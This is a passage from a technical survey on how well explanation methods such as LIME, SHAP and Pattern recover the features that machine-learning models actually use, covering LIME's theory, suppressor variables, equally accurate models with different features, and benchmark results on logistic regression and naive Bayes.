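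The logistic regression avoids the problem because a word that isn't in the review adds nothing to its sum. Its gold set is the words in the review with non-zero coefficients, and deleting any of them changes the sum.

### Why LIME recovers a linear model

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out mathematically what LIME's weights should be for simple text models. They studied the regression step alone, without the Lasso or any other limit on the number of words. Let $Z$ be a table with one row per perturbed sample, holding a 1 for the intercept and then a 0 or 1 for each word. Let $W$ hold the closeness weights on its diagonal, and let $y$ be the list of the model's outputs. The weighted least-squares solution is

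$$\hat\beta=(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}W\,y$$

LIME picks the samples and their closeness weights without using the model, so the model affects the result only through $y$. Everything to the left of $y$ is a fixed table of numbers. If one model is the sum of two others, its outputs are the sums of theirs, and so are its LIME weights:

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^{f}+\beta^{g}$$

A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of its trees, so LIME's weights for the forest are the average of its weights for the trees, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau use this property to break a complicated model into simple pieces and analyse each one.

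The simplest case is a model that returns 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it isn't. A linear surrogate can copy this model perfectly by giving that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. Likewise, if a model adds a fixed amount for each word present, LIME's weights are exactly those amounts, because the surrogate and the model have the same form.

Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values instead of simple presence. TF-IDF stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency, and it gives a high value to a word that is common in the document but rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the value of word $j$ is

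$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $N_j$ is the number of documents that contain the word. In a collection of 1,600 reviews, a word that occurs in all of them has $v_j=1$, while a word that occurs in 40 has $v_j\approx4.7$. One use of the rarer word therefore counts nearly as much as five uses of the common one. Dividing by the square root gives every document's vector the same length.

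That division complicates the analysis, because each deletion makes the denominator smaller and raises the values of the words that remain. If LIME deletes "the" from a review, the value of "dull" goes up slightly. Mardaoui and Garreau used an approximation that assumes a very wide neighbourhood and no single dominant word. For a linear model with coefficients $\lambda_j$, they found

$$\beta_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

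The product $\lambda_j\phi_j$ is the word's contribution to the model's output for this document. Since the factor of 1.36 is the same for every word, LIME should rank the words correctly and give them the right signs. Words with a coefficient of zero should get weights near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau checked the formula by running LIME 100 times on a document with 29 distinct words. The weights were close to the prediction even at the default width, which is much narrower than the theory assumes.

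According to this theory, LIME should easily recover the words used by a model that relies on at most ten of a review's words. Those words get sizeable weights and the rest get almost none, so the ten largest weights include the whole gold set. LIME still missed some gold words, which needs an explanation.

One possible reason is that LIME fits the model's probability, which in a logistic regression isn't quite linear in the words. The probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same word has a smaller effect in a review whose probability is already close to either end. Another possible reason is the Lasso step, which chose the words in the 2016 experiment but isn't covered by the theory. In Maas's rerun, SHAP recovered every gold word of the original logistic regressions with the same 15,000 samples, which suggests that the task itself wasn't the obstacle.

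Sampling noise is a third candidate, and the theory does little to rule it out. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights stabilize with enough samples, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu^2=\sigma^2/2$. At the default width, this factor alone is about $10^{69}$. Their experiments with 5,000 samples agreed well with the formulas, so the true requirement must be far lower, but the evidence for this is experimental.

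### Rules that need several words

A tree's output can also be a sum of simple pieces. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be 1 when "food", "about" and "everything" are present and 0 when they aren't. Mardaoui and Garreau write their small tree as

$$z_1+(1-z_1)z_2z_3=z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3$$

Each term on the right is a product of word indicators, which equals 1 only if all its words are present. If we know LIME's weights for a product of $p$ words, we can add up the weights for each term to get the weights for the tree.

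Let $\alpha_p$ be the average, over all perturbed samples, of the closeness weight multiplied by 1 if $p$ particular words have all survived and by 0 if they haven't. For a long document, Mardaoui and Garreau's general formula simplifies to a weight of

$$\frac{\alpha_p-\alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

for each of the $p$ words, and close to 0 for all the others.

If the neighbourhood is very wide, all samples count equally, and $\alpha_p$ is just the probability that all $p$ words survive. When LIME deletes a share $t$ of the words, that probability is about $(1-t)^p$. Every share is equally likely, and the average of $(1-t)^p$ over all shares from 0 to 1 is $1/(p+1)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

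$$\frac{\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}}{\frac12-\frac13}=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

So a word gets a weight of 1 if it decides the output alone, 0.5 if the rule needs two words, and 0.3 if it needs three. For the tree, the weights are

$$w_{food}=1+0-0.3=0.7$$

$$w_{about}=w_{everything}=0+0.5-0.3=0.2$$

These numbers are calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, not taken from their experiments. The full formula gives the same values to two decimal places with the same wide neighbourhood but only 35 distinct words, as in the Yelp review they used to test this tree.

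A more intuitive calculation gives the same numbers. With a wide neighbourhood, a word's weight is proportional to the average output for copies that keep the word minus the average for copies that keep a typical word. Copies that keep "food" always have an output of 1, and copies that keep "about" average 0.833. Copies that keep a typical word, which here is an irrelevant one, average 0.767. The differences are 0.233 and 0.067, and multiplying them by 3, the constant for this limit, gives weights of 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for "about".

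When a review contains "food", the tree stops at its first test without checking for the other two words. If the experimenter defines the gold set as the words tested, it contains only "food". LIME would list all three words because its weights average over many altered copies of the review, rather than reflecting only the words that settled this prediction. The two extra words don't lower LIME's score when the explanation has ten slots and is scored on recall.

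The weights depend on the width of the neighbourhood. At the software's default width, the formula gives about 0.57 for "food" in a long review and still 0.20 for each of the others. If the neighbourhood were so narrow that only copies missing a single word counted, all three weights would fall to 0, because no single deletion changes this tree's output. The greedy method has the same problem. LIME succeeds on the tree because it also uses copies well beyond the closest ones, even though it is meant to be a local method.

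Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME on the tree 100 times at its default settings. The results agreed with their exact predictions, and the word nearest the top of the tree had the largest weight.

Each word's weight shrinks as a rule requires more words. The table shows these weights, again calculated from the formula for a long document, for rules that return 1 only if all of their words are present.

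| Words the rule needs | Weight per word, very wide neighbourhood | Weight per word, default width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the last row, deleting any one of the ten words changes the output from 1 to 0, yet each word has a weight below 0.1. The weights are low because most copies have already lost at least one of the other nine words, and in those copies deleting the tenth has no effect. With enough samples, the ten words would still rank above the irrelevant ones, but when samples are limited, noise can lift an irrelevant word above a weight of 0.05 much more easily than above 0.5. The greedy method would do even worse on this rule, since it would delete one word, change the class and stop with a recall of 0.1.

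The trees in the 2016 experiment were mostly at the easy end of this table. Reviews had about 1.5 gold words on average, so the typical prediction depended on the presence of one or two words. The score of over 90% is what we would expect from the theory for such trees, and it is weak evidence about models whose predictions require many words together.

### Data in tables

LIME works differently on tables of numbers, such as medical measurements, and the theory is less favourable there. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default version, which divides the range of each feature into bins, normally four, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make a sample, LIME picks one bin at random for every feature and draws a value from it. For each feature, the surrogate gets a 1 instead of the value if the sample is in the same bin as the input being explained, and a 0 if it isn't.

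If the neighbourhood is very wide and there are $B$ bins, the weight of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\frac{B}{B-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{same bin as the input}]-\mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

LIME compares the model's average output when the feature stays in its bin with the model's overall average. A feature that the model never uses doesn't affect either average, so its weight is 0, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that this holds for other widths too.

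They also proved that for a linear model, LIME's weight for each feature is the feature's coefficient multiplied by a factor that varies between features. This factor is the average value in the input's own bin minus the average value in the other bins. Suppose the four bins of a feature have average values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the input is in the third. The other three average 4.33, so LIME's weight is −1.33 times the coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, the weight is negative. The negative weight is reasonable if the reader understands that the comparison is with other typical values, but it is easy to misread as the direction of the feature's effect.

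The constant can even be zero. If a feature has three bins with averages 1, 2 and 3, and its value falls in the middle bin, it gets no weight, however large its coefficient, and a gold-set test would count it as missed. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a weight can also fall to zero at particular neighbourhood widths, so the explanation can miss a feature that the model uses.

LIME depends only on a model's outputs, so an opaque model that gives nearly the same outputs as a readable one should get a similar explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a limit on how much the two explanations can differ. With ten features, four bins and the default width, the limit is about 14 times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the two sets of LIME weights differ by at most about 0.14. This is a worst case, and the output difference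 is measured over every possible sample, including combinations of values that never occur in real data.

Trees cause a different difficulty, because the thresholds at which a tree changes its output needn't match the edges of LIME's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that this mismatch produces artefacts that may mislead the reader. For example, a tree might use a feature whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, returning 1 if the value is above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. For an input of 0.8, the tree returns 0. LIME puts this input in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1, and about 35% of the values it draws there are above 0.9. In the other bins the output is always 0, so Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives the feature a weight of +0.35. The user reads that a value above 0.75 raised the output, although 0 is the lowest output the tree can give. An input of 0.95, for which the tree returns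 1, would get the same explanation because it is in the same bin. Recall would be 1 in both cases, since the tree does use the feature.

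## Whether the right answer lies in the data or in the model

In the 2016 recovery test, the gold sets came from reading the models. Neural networks can't be read this way, so many benchmarks take the right answer from the data instead. Researchers write a rule that produces the labels, train an opaque model on the labelled data, and count an explanation as correct if it names the features in the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong thing.

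The features that distinguish the classes in the data can easily differ from the features the model uses. Suppose a researcher generates artificial reviews and puts both "superb" and "gripping" in every positive review and neither word in any negative one. A decision tree trained on them separates the classes perfectly with a single split on "superb". An explanation that names only "superb" describes the tree correctly, but its recall against the researcher's rule is 0.5. Adding "gripping" to the explanation would raise its recall to 1, even though the tree doesn't use that word.

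Benchmarks for graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked points such as molecules, can treat a planted pattern as the right explanation even when the model doesn't rely on it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a case where one class contains pattern A and the other contains pattern B. A model can detect only B and predict class A whenever B is missing, so a faithful explanation of that prediction would not point to pattern A. In another benchmark, the planted pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone also gave the correct prediction in nearly all cases.

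### The blame problem

A bad score in such a test could mean that the explanation method failed or that the model didn't work the way the test assumed. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same difficulty with odd-looking explanations, where nobody can tell by inspection whether the method went wrong or exposed a real fault in the model.

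Akhavan Rahnama finds that in almost every kind of test, an explanation can do badly for reasons other than its own quality. Some researchers scramble a neural network's weights and expect the explanations to change, but the network may have kept some of what it learned. Others ask people to predict a model's output from an explanation, and people may do badly because they don't understand the task. In a deletion test, LIME might highlight the body of a bird in a photograph, and the model might still predict "bird" after the researcher removes the body. The result counts against LIME, although Akhavan Rahnama thinks the model is at fault.

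The bird example is less convincing than the others. LIME gets its weights from the model's outputs on images with parts removed, so if those outputs are unreliable, the explanation is too. The outputs may also correctly show that the model didn't need the bird's body.

According to Akhavan Rahnama, only tests on readable models avoid the blame problem, because the right answer comes from the same model that the method explains. But a method that succeeds on a readable model may fail on an opaque one, and researchers have to define the right answer separately for each type of model. For logistic regression, some use the coefficients, while Akhavan Rahnama prefers each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. If two features have coefficients of 2 and −1 and values of 0.1 and 3, the first feature ranks higher by coefficient, but the second ranks higher by product, because −3 is larger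 than 0.2 in absolute value.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare the values of the scores or their order. If two features have true scores of 0.5 and 0.4, an explanation that gives them 0.40 and 0.45 is close in value but gets the order wrong, while one that gives them 1.0 and 0.1 gets the order right but is much further off in value.

### A feature that helps without being informative

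The features related to the label in the data can differ from the features the model uses, even when the model has learned its task perfectly. This happens with a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of sex as a suppressor when a disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of a physiological marker differs between them.

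In this invented example, let $y$ be +1 for a patient who is ill and −1 for one who is healthy, and let $d$ be +1 for women and −1 for men. The measured level is $x_1 = y + d$, and the patient's record also gives the sex, $x_2 = d$. The four kinds of patient are equally common.

| Patient | $y$ | Level $x_1$ | Sex $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
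| Ill man | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Healthy man | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A level of 0 means illness in a man and health in a woman. A model that sees only the level has to guess for half the patients, so it is right 75% of the time. A model that sees only the sex is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But a model that subtracts one from the other is always right:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

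The best linear model therefore has a weight of +1 for the level and −1 for sex, although sex is unrelated to the disease.

For a linear model, the usual form of SHAP scores each feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average. Both averages are 0 here. For the ill man, the level gets $1 \times 0 = 0$ and sex gets $-1 \times (-1) = +1$. A doctor would conclude from these scores that the model classifies this patient as ill entirely because he is male. A more sensible interpretation is that a level of 0 is high for a man, but separate scores can't show that.

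Wilming, Haufe and their co-authors argue that such scores mislead people. The doctor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or may know that it doesn't and reject a model that is never wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues extend the argument to hiring in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). A model that gives weight to sex may be using it to remove the effect of sex from another measurement, which would make its output fairer. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method should give importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target.

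One way to satisfy it in this example is the Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014. It replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together. If $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the features and $w$ the model's weights, the scores are

$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

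The level gets 1 and sex gets 0.

### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a larger version of this problem from artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. A pattern that depended on the label appeared in the upper left and lower left of each image. A second pattern, which varied at random, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper-right pixels were suppressors, because a model could use them to subtract the random pattern from the upper left.

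They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, with the label pattern at five strengths, and trained logistic regressions on them. Only pixels in the label pattern counted as correct. The score was the probability that a correct pixel ranks above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME's median score stayed at about 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1. LIME gave the upper right about as much importance as the upper left.

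Much of the contrast with LIME's recall of over 90% in the 2016 experiment comes from how a correct answer was defined. The 2016 experiment counted any word with a non-zero coefficient as correct. The image classifiers had no penalty to push coefficients to zero, so nearly every pixel would have been correct by that definition, including the suppressors. The score of 0.6 therefore doesn't measure how well LIME described the classifiers. Pattern's high score is unsurprising, since on this kind of data its formula estimates the pattern that defines the correct pixels.

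Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically what a range of methods do with two features. The noise in the features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first feature is related to the label. The weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

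With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. This ratio depends partly on units, since recording $x_2$ in grams instead of kilograms would make its weight a thousand times smaller, but no change of units would make the weight zero. LIME reproduces these weights up to a constant factor if it samples each feature independently from a normal distribution. SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops, also give importance to the suppressor. The methods that gave the suppressor no importance, including Pattern, all use the correlations in the training data.

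The same analysis shows that common faithfulness measures can't settle the dispute, because they also give high scores to explanations that name the suppressor. In the four-patient example, shuffling the sex column lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to four tasks, most of which need a non-linear model. They generated 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, and made 12 datasets by combining the tasks with three kinds of background. They tested 16 explanation methods, including LIME, on models with an accuracy of at least 80%. One background was smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so pixels outside a shape can help a model remove noise from those inside it. Most methods scored worse on this background than on unsmoothed noise. On two of the tasks, a simple edge-detection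 filter beat nearly all the explanation methods.

The edge filter doesn't use the model, so its output can't describe what the model does. Its success shows that a method can score well on this benchmark by finding the shapes in the picture. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only part of a shape, and they chose measures that are lenient about missing pixels. Those measures still penalise any importance given to the background, even when the model uses it.

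*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the Pattern correction to LIME. Its method, PatternLocal, runs LIME's surrogate on real training examples close to the input and scores each feature by its covariance with the surrogate's output. In a small test problem with three features, LIME gave substantial importance to a feature that contained only noise, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS after extensive tuning. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true label because, they write, using the label would explain the task and not the model.

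The drawback of this compromise is that covariance can also give importance to a feature that the model ignores. In the artificial reviews, "gripping" always occurs together with "superb", so both words have the same covariance with the tree's output, and Pattern would score them equally.

### The question that each side answers

The reply to Wilming and Haufe is that the model uses $x_2$, so a faithful explanation has to include it. Suppose a clerk records the ill man as a woman. His level is still 0, but $x_2$ changes from −1 to +1, so the output falls from +1 to −1 and the model classifies him as healthy. An explanation that left out sex would not show that this recording error could change the classification.

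Before these benchmarks appeared, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) made the general case for choosing according to purpose. The paper compared two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and the observational version uses the correlations between them. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, the interventional version gave that feature no importance, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features such as waist size.

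Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational rankings of features in two tests. In the first, they took a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults and moved applicants' most important features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, and they recovered more of the 40 with the observational ranking. They conclude that a loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model while a biologist wants to know about the genes, and that most uses of explanations resemble the applicant's case.

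But being "true to the data" in their sense doesn't satisfy Haufe's requirement. In the observational version, the expected output for the ill man is 0 given only his level, 0 given only his sex, and 1 given both, so each feature gets half the credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model "uses" sex. Among real patients, the level and the sex change together, so an ill woman differs from an ill man in both, yet the model's output is the same for the two. Subtracting $x_2$ makes the output statistically independent of sex. Changing only the sex on the record creates a combination that may not match any real person.

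But sex matters once the level is known. Among patients with a level of 0, every man is ill and every woman is healthy. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated things become associated among cases with the same value of something they both affect. Here, illness and sex both affect the level. The paper argues that importance scores can't be interpreted without knowing such causal relationships.

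The disagreement is therefore mostly about which question the explanation should answer. Sex is the wrong answer for a doctor who asks whether men are at greater risk, but it has to be on the list for an engineer who asks which columns the model needs or what happens when one contains an error. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that finding influential inputs can be useful for debugging, but consider it insufficient without the distribution of the training data. Those who look for the right answer in the model use the word "faithful" more accurately, since faithfulness concerns what the model does. However, Wilming and Haufe are right that people often take a list of important features as information about the world.

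Neither definition identifies a spurious feature by itself. In the newsgroup example, the header word "Posting" influenced the classifier and was strongly associated with atheism in the training data, so it counts as important under both definitions. Recognizing it as spurious requires knowing that the association wouldn't hold elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues accept this limit and call their property necessary but not sufficient.

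### Checking that the model learned the rule

A benchmark that generates its data from a known rule can still test faithfulness if the researchers first show that the model learned the rule. *AIDE* (2024), which explains predictions by pointing to training examples, checks this in one test. The researchers planted the rule that all French messages are spam, then measured the trained model's accuracy on messages the rule covers before scoring any explanation.

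Checking whether a model follows a planted rule can greatly change the result of the test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in the instructions given to five models. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed 33.7% of them, while the others, with 4 billion or more, followed 88% to 97%. An explanation that left out the planted trigger would often have been correct for the smallest model, because that model didn't follow most of the rules.

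Good accuracy doesn't show that a model uses a particular feature if other features can produce the same accuracy, as with the tree that ignored "gripping". Researchers also have to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their right answers this way, by removing one part of an input at a time and recording the change in output. This can miss a feature the model uses if another can replace it, as happened with the tree that tested for "food". Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing the model by hand or planting a signal that the model has to use.

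Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a feature in the data and also tested what each model had learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark. In the second, the watermark appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first version scored 0.92 on similar pictures (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture. So only the first group relied on the watermark to recognise dogs.

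The explanations barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods, not including LIME, gave to the watermarked area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while the version used for training explained at most 3%. The methods also highlighted the watermark for networks that had never seen one in training. Some of that may be accurate, because an unfamiliar mark can affect a network's output. But a faithful method should have given the watermark clearly more importance in the networks that depended on it. This is stronger evidence against the methods than the suppressor benchmarks provide, because it doesn't rely on a definition of importance based on the data.

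### Equally accurate models that use different features

Even when a model has learned its task well, the data may not determine which features it uses. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as the models that perform about equally well after training on the same data. In the artificial reviews, one tree might test for "superb" and another for "gripping". Both would classify every review the same way, but their faithful explanations would share no words.

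*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this for correlated features that play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping two such features wherever a trained model uses them gives a new model that is just as accurate but relies on the second feature as much as the original relied on the first. By the theorem, a standard training procedure with some randomness can produce models that rank the two features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of them.

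Such differences seem to be common in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the explanations differed in at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. The first figure rose to 87.6% when one model was linear and the other was based on trees. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found markedly different explanations among image models that were nearly equal in accuracy and predicted the same class. Errors in the attribution methods used for these comparisons may account for part of the disagreement, although the first paper attributes it to real differences between the models.

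A benchmark that takes its gold set from the data uses the same right answer for all of these models, but that answer can't be faithful to every one of them. The differences between models also matter in fairness audits. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a case in which sex was among the three most important features for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that made the same prediction. An audit would flag only the logistic regression.

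## Tests on other models whose reasoning is known

The 2016 gold sets listed the features a model used, but not how much each contributed. For some models, researchers can calculate the contributions too, which allows a stricter test. Later studies ran this kind of test first on simple classifiers and then on neural networks.

### Exact scores for two simple classifiers

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with exact scores from logistic regression and naive Bayes. Both models' reasoning can be read directly, so a mismatch can be attributed to the explanation rather than the model.

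A logistic regression's probability isn't a sum of separate contributions, but its log-odds are. The odds of a class are its probability $P$ divided by the probability of the other class. If the features have values $x_j$ and coefficients $w_j$, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

Rahnama and colleagues took each term $w_jx_j$ as the feature's true score. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are also a sum. The version they used describes each feature with one bell curve per class, and each feature's term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' heights at the feature's value. If a certain temperature is twice as likely among ill patients as among healthy ones, it adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the log-odds of illness, whatever the other features are.

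Rahnama and colleagues had every method explain the log-odds rather than the probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1. They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. For each prediction, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their scores and compared this ranking with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

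The table shows averages over 20 tabular datasets. In the main experiment, Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numeric features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They also tried min-max scaling, which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1, and robust scaling, which subtracts the median and divides by the range of the middle half of the values.

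| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standardised | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | Min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression | Robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | Standardised | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | Min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | Robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

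The correlations behind these averages varied widely between datasets. With standardised features and logistic regression, LIME's correlation was 0.81 on breast cancer data but 0.05 on data about donors, and SHAP's was −0.30 on insurance data. Which method scored best also depended on the measure. When Rahnama and colleagues compared the scores by cosine or Euclidean similarity instead of by rank, LIME came first on standardised data for both models. After min-max scaling, SHAP came first for logistic regression, while LIME still came first for naive Bayes.

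These results look much worse than LIME's recall of over 90% in 2016, but this test is much harder. In 2016 LIME could list ten words and only had to include two or three particular ones, in any order. Here it had to rank every feature correctly, including minor ones whose scores are almost equal.

### Measuring from zero or from the average

The score $w_jx_j$ is the difference a feature makes compared with a value of zero. SHAP uses the feature's average, $\bar{x}_j$, instead of zero, so its score for a linear model is $w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$.

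Suppose a model of hospital patients has a coefficient of 0.02 for blood pressure, and a patient has a reading of 130 when the average is 125. Blood pressure's score is $0.02\times130=2.6$ if measured from zero and $0.02\times5=0.1$ if measured from the average. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, but both scores are correct, because the patient's log-odds are 2.6 higher than they would be with a reading of zero and 0.1 higher than with an average one.

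Changing the starting point from which a feature is measured only moves a constant into the intercept. The total stays the same, so we can't tell from the model's predictions which starting point is right. Rahnama and colleagues nevertheless defend $w_jx_j$, which measures each feature from zero, as the only decomposition that the model uses.

The choice of baseline can change how the features rank. Suppose the model also has a coefficient of 0.5 for previous admissions, and this patient has had three, compared with an average of one. Admissions then score 1.5 when measured from zero and 1.0 when measured from the average, so blood pressure ranks first by one method and second by the other.

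Rescaling the data changes which original value becomes 0. In the next table, the lowest blood pressure in the data is 80 and the median is 124, while the lowest and median number of admissions are both 0. The coefficients change with each scale so that the model's predictions stay the same.

| Scaling | What zero stands for | Blood pressure | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | 2.60 | 1.50 |
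| Min-max | The lowest value | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Robust | The median | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| Standardised | The average | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The "true" score of blood pressure varies by a factor of 26 although the model's prediction for each patient stays the same. This probably accounts for most of the fall in LIME's correlation from 0.497 to 0.15 under min-max scaling. LIME's default version for tables sorts values into bins by their rank, so rescaling should hardly affect its explanations. Permutation importance compares each value with typical ones, and its correlation fell slightly further, from 0.550 to 0.165. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed.

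The naive Bayes results support this interpretation. The known answer for that model depends on the ratio of two curve heights, which rescaling doesn't affect, and the three methods' correlations changed little with the scaling. Rahnama and colleagues left open why scaling mattered for only one of their two models.

SHAP's results fit the same pattern. Under robust scaling its correlation was above 0.95 on five datasets, as we would expect if the software measured from the median. Rahnama and colleagues don't state which reference values they gave it. On Spambase, a set of emails described mostly by word frequencies, SHAP scored 0.967 with robust scaling and 0.244 with standardised features. Most emails lack any given word, so the median frequency is usually zero while the average is higher.

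But the starting point can't explain all of the disagreement. Standardisation sets the average of every numeric feature to zero, so in the main experiment the two ways of measuring agree on numeric features. They still differ on categories, which Rahnama and colleagues coded as columns of zeros and ones. On a diabetes dataset with only numeric features, LIME's correlation was good but imperfect, at 0.775. LIME's bins are a likely cause of the remaining error. If a standardised feature follows a bell curve, values of 0.05 and 0.6 both fall in the third of four bins. LIME gives both a weight of about 0.43 times the coefficient, although the known answer is twelve times as large for 0.6 as for 0.05.

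Permutation importance had a correlation of only 0.593 on the same dataset, although its published formula implies a correlation close to 1. For a linear model, the formula gives a score of $w_j(\bar{x}_j-x_j)$, which after standardisation has exactly the same size as the known answer. The code may have differed from the description, so small gaps between the averages in the first table deserve little weight. Rahnama and colleagues could not explain why permutation importance came first, but the formula makes that result less surprising.

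*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) later added linear regression to the models tested. According to *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS*, an online summary of that work, LIME and SHAP explained linear regression faithfully but failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes.

### A logistic regression on hospital notes

The starting point matters much less for text, where zero means that a word is absent. LIME also compares a word's presence with its absence by deleting the word. LIME can still miss the words that a linear model uses, as Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*.

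They trained a logistic regression to predict from admission notes whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. For one patient's note, they compared the model's true top terms with the top words from LIME and SHAP. SHAP's list was almost identical to the true one, but it included "coumadin", a blood thinner, and left out a placeholder that stood for any number. LIME's list shared only two terms with the true one, "intubated" and "unrespons", the stem of "unresponsive".

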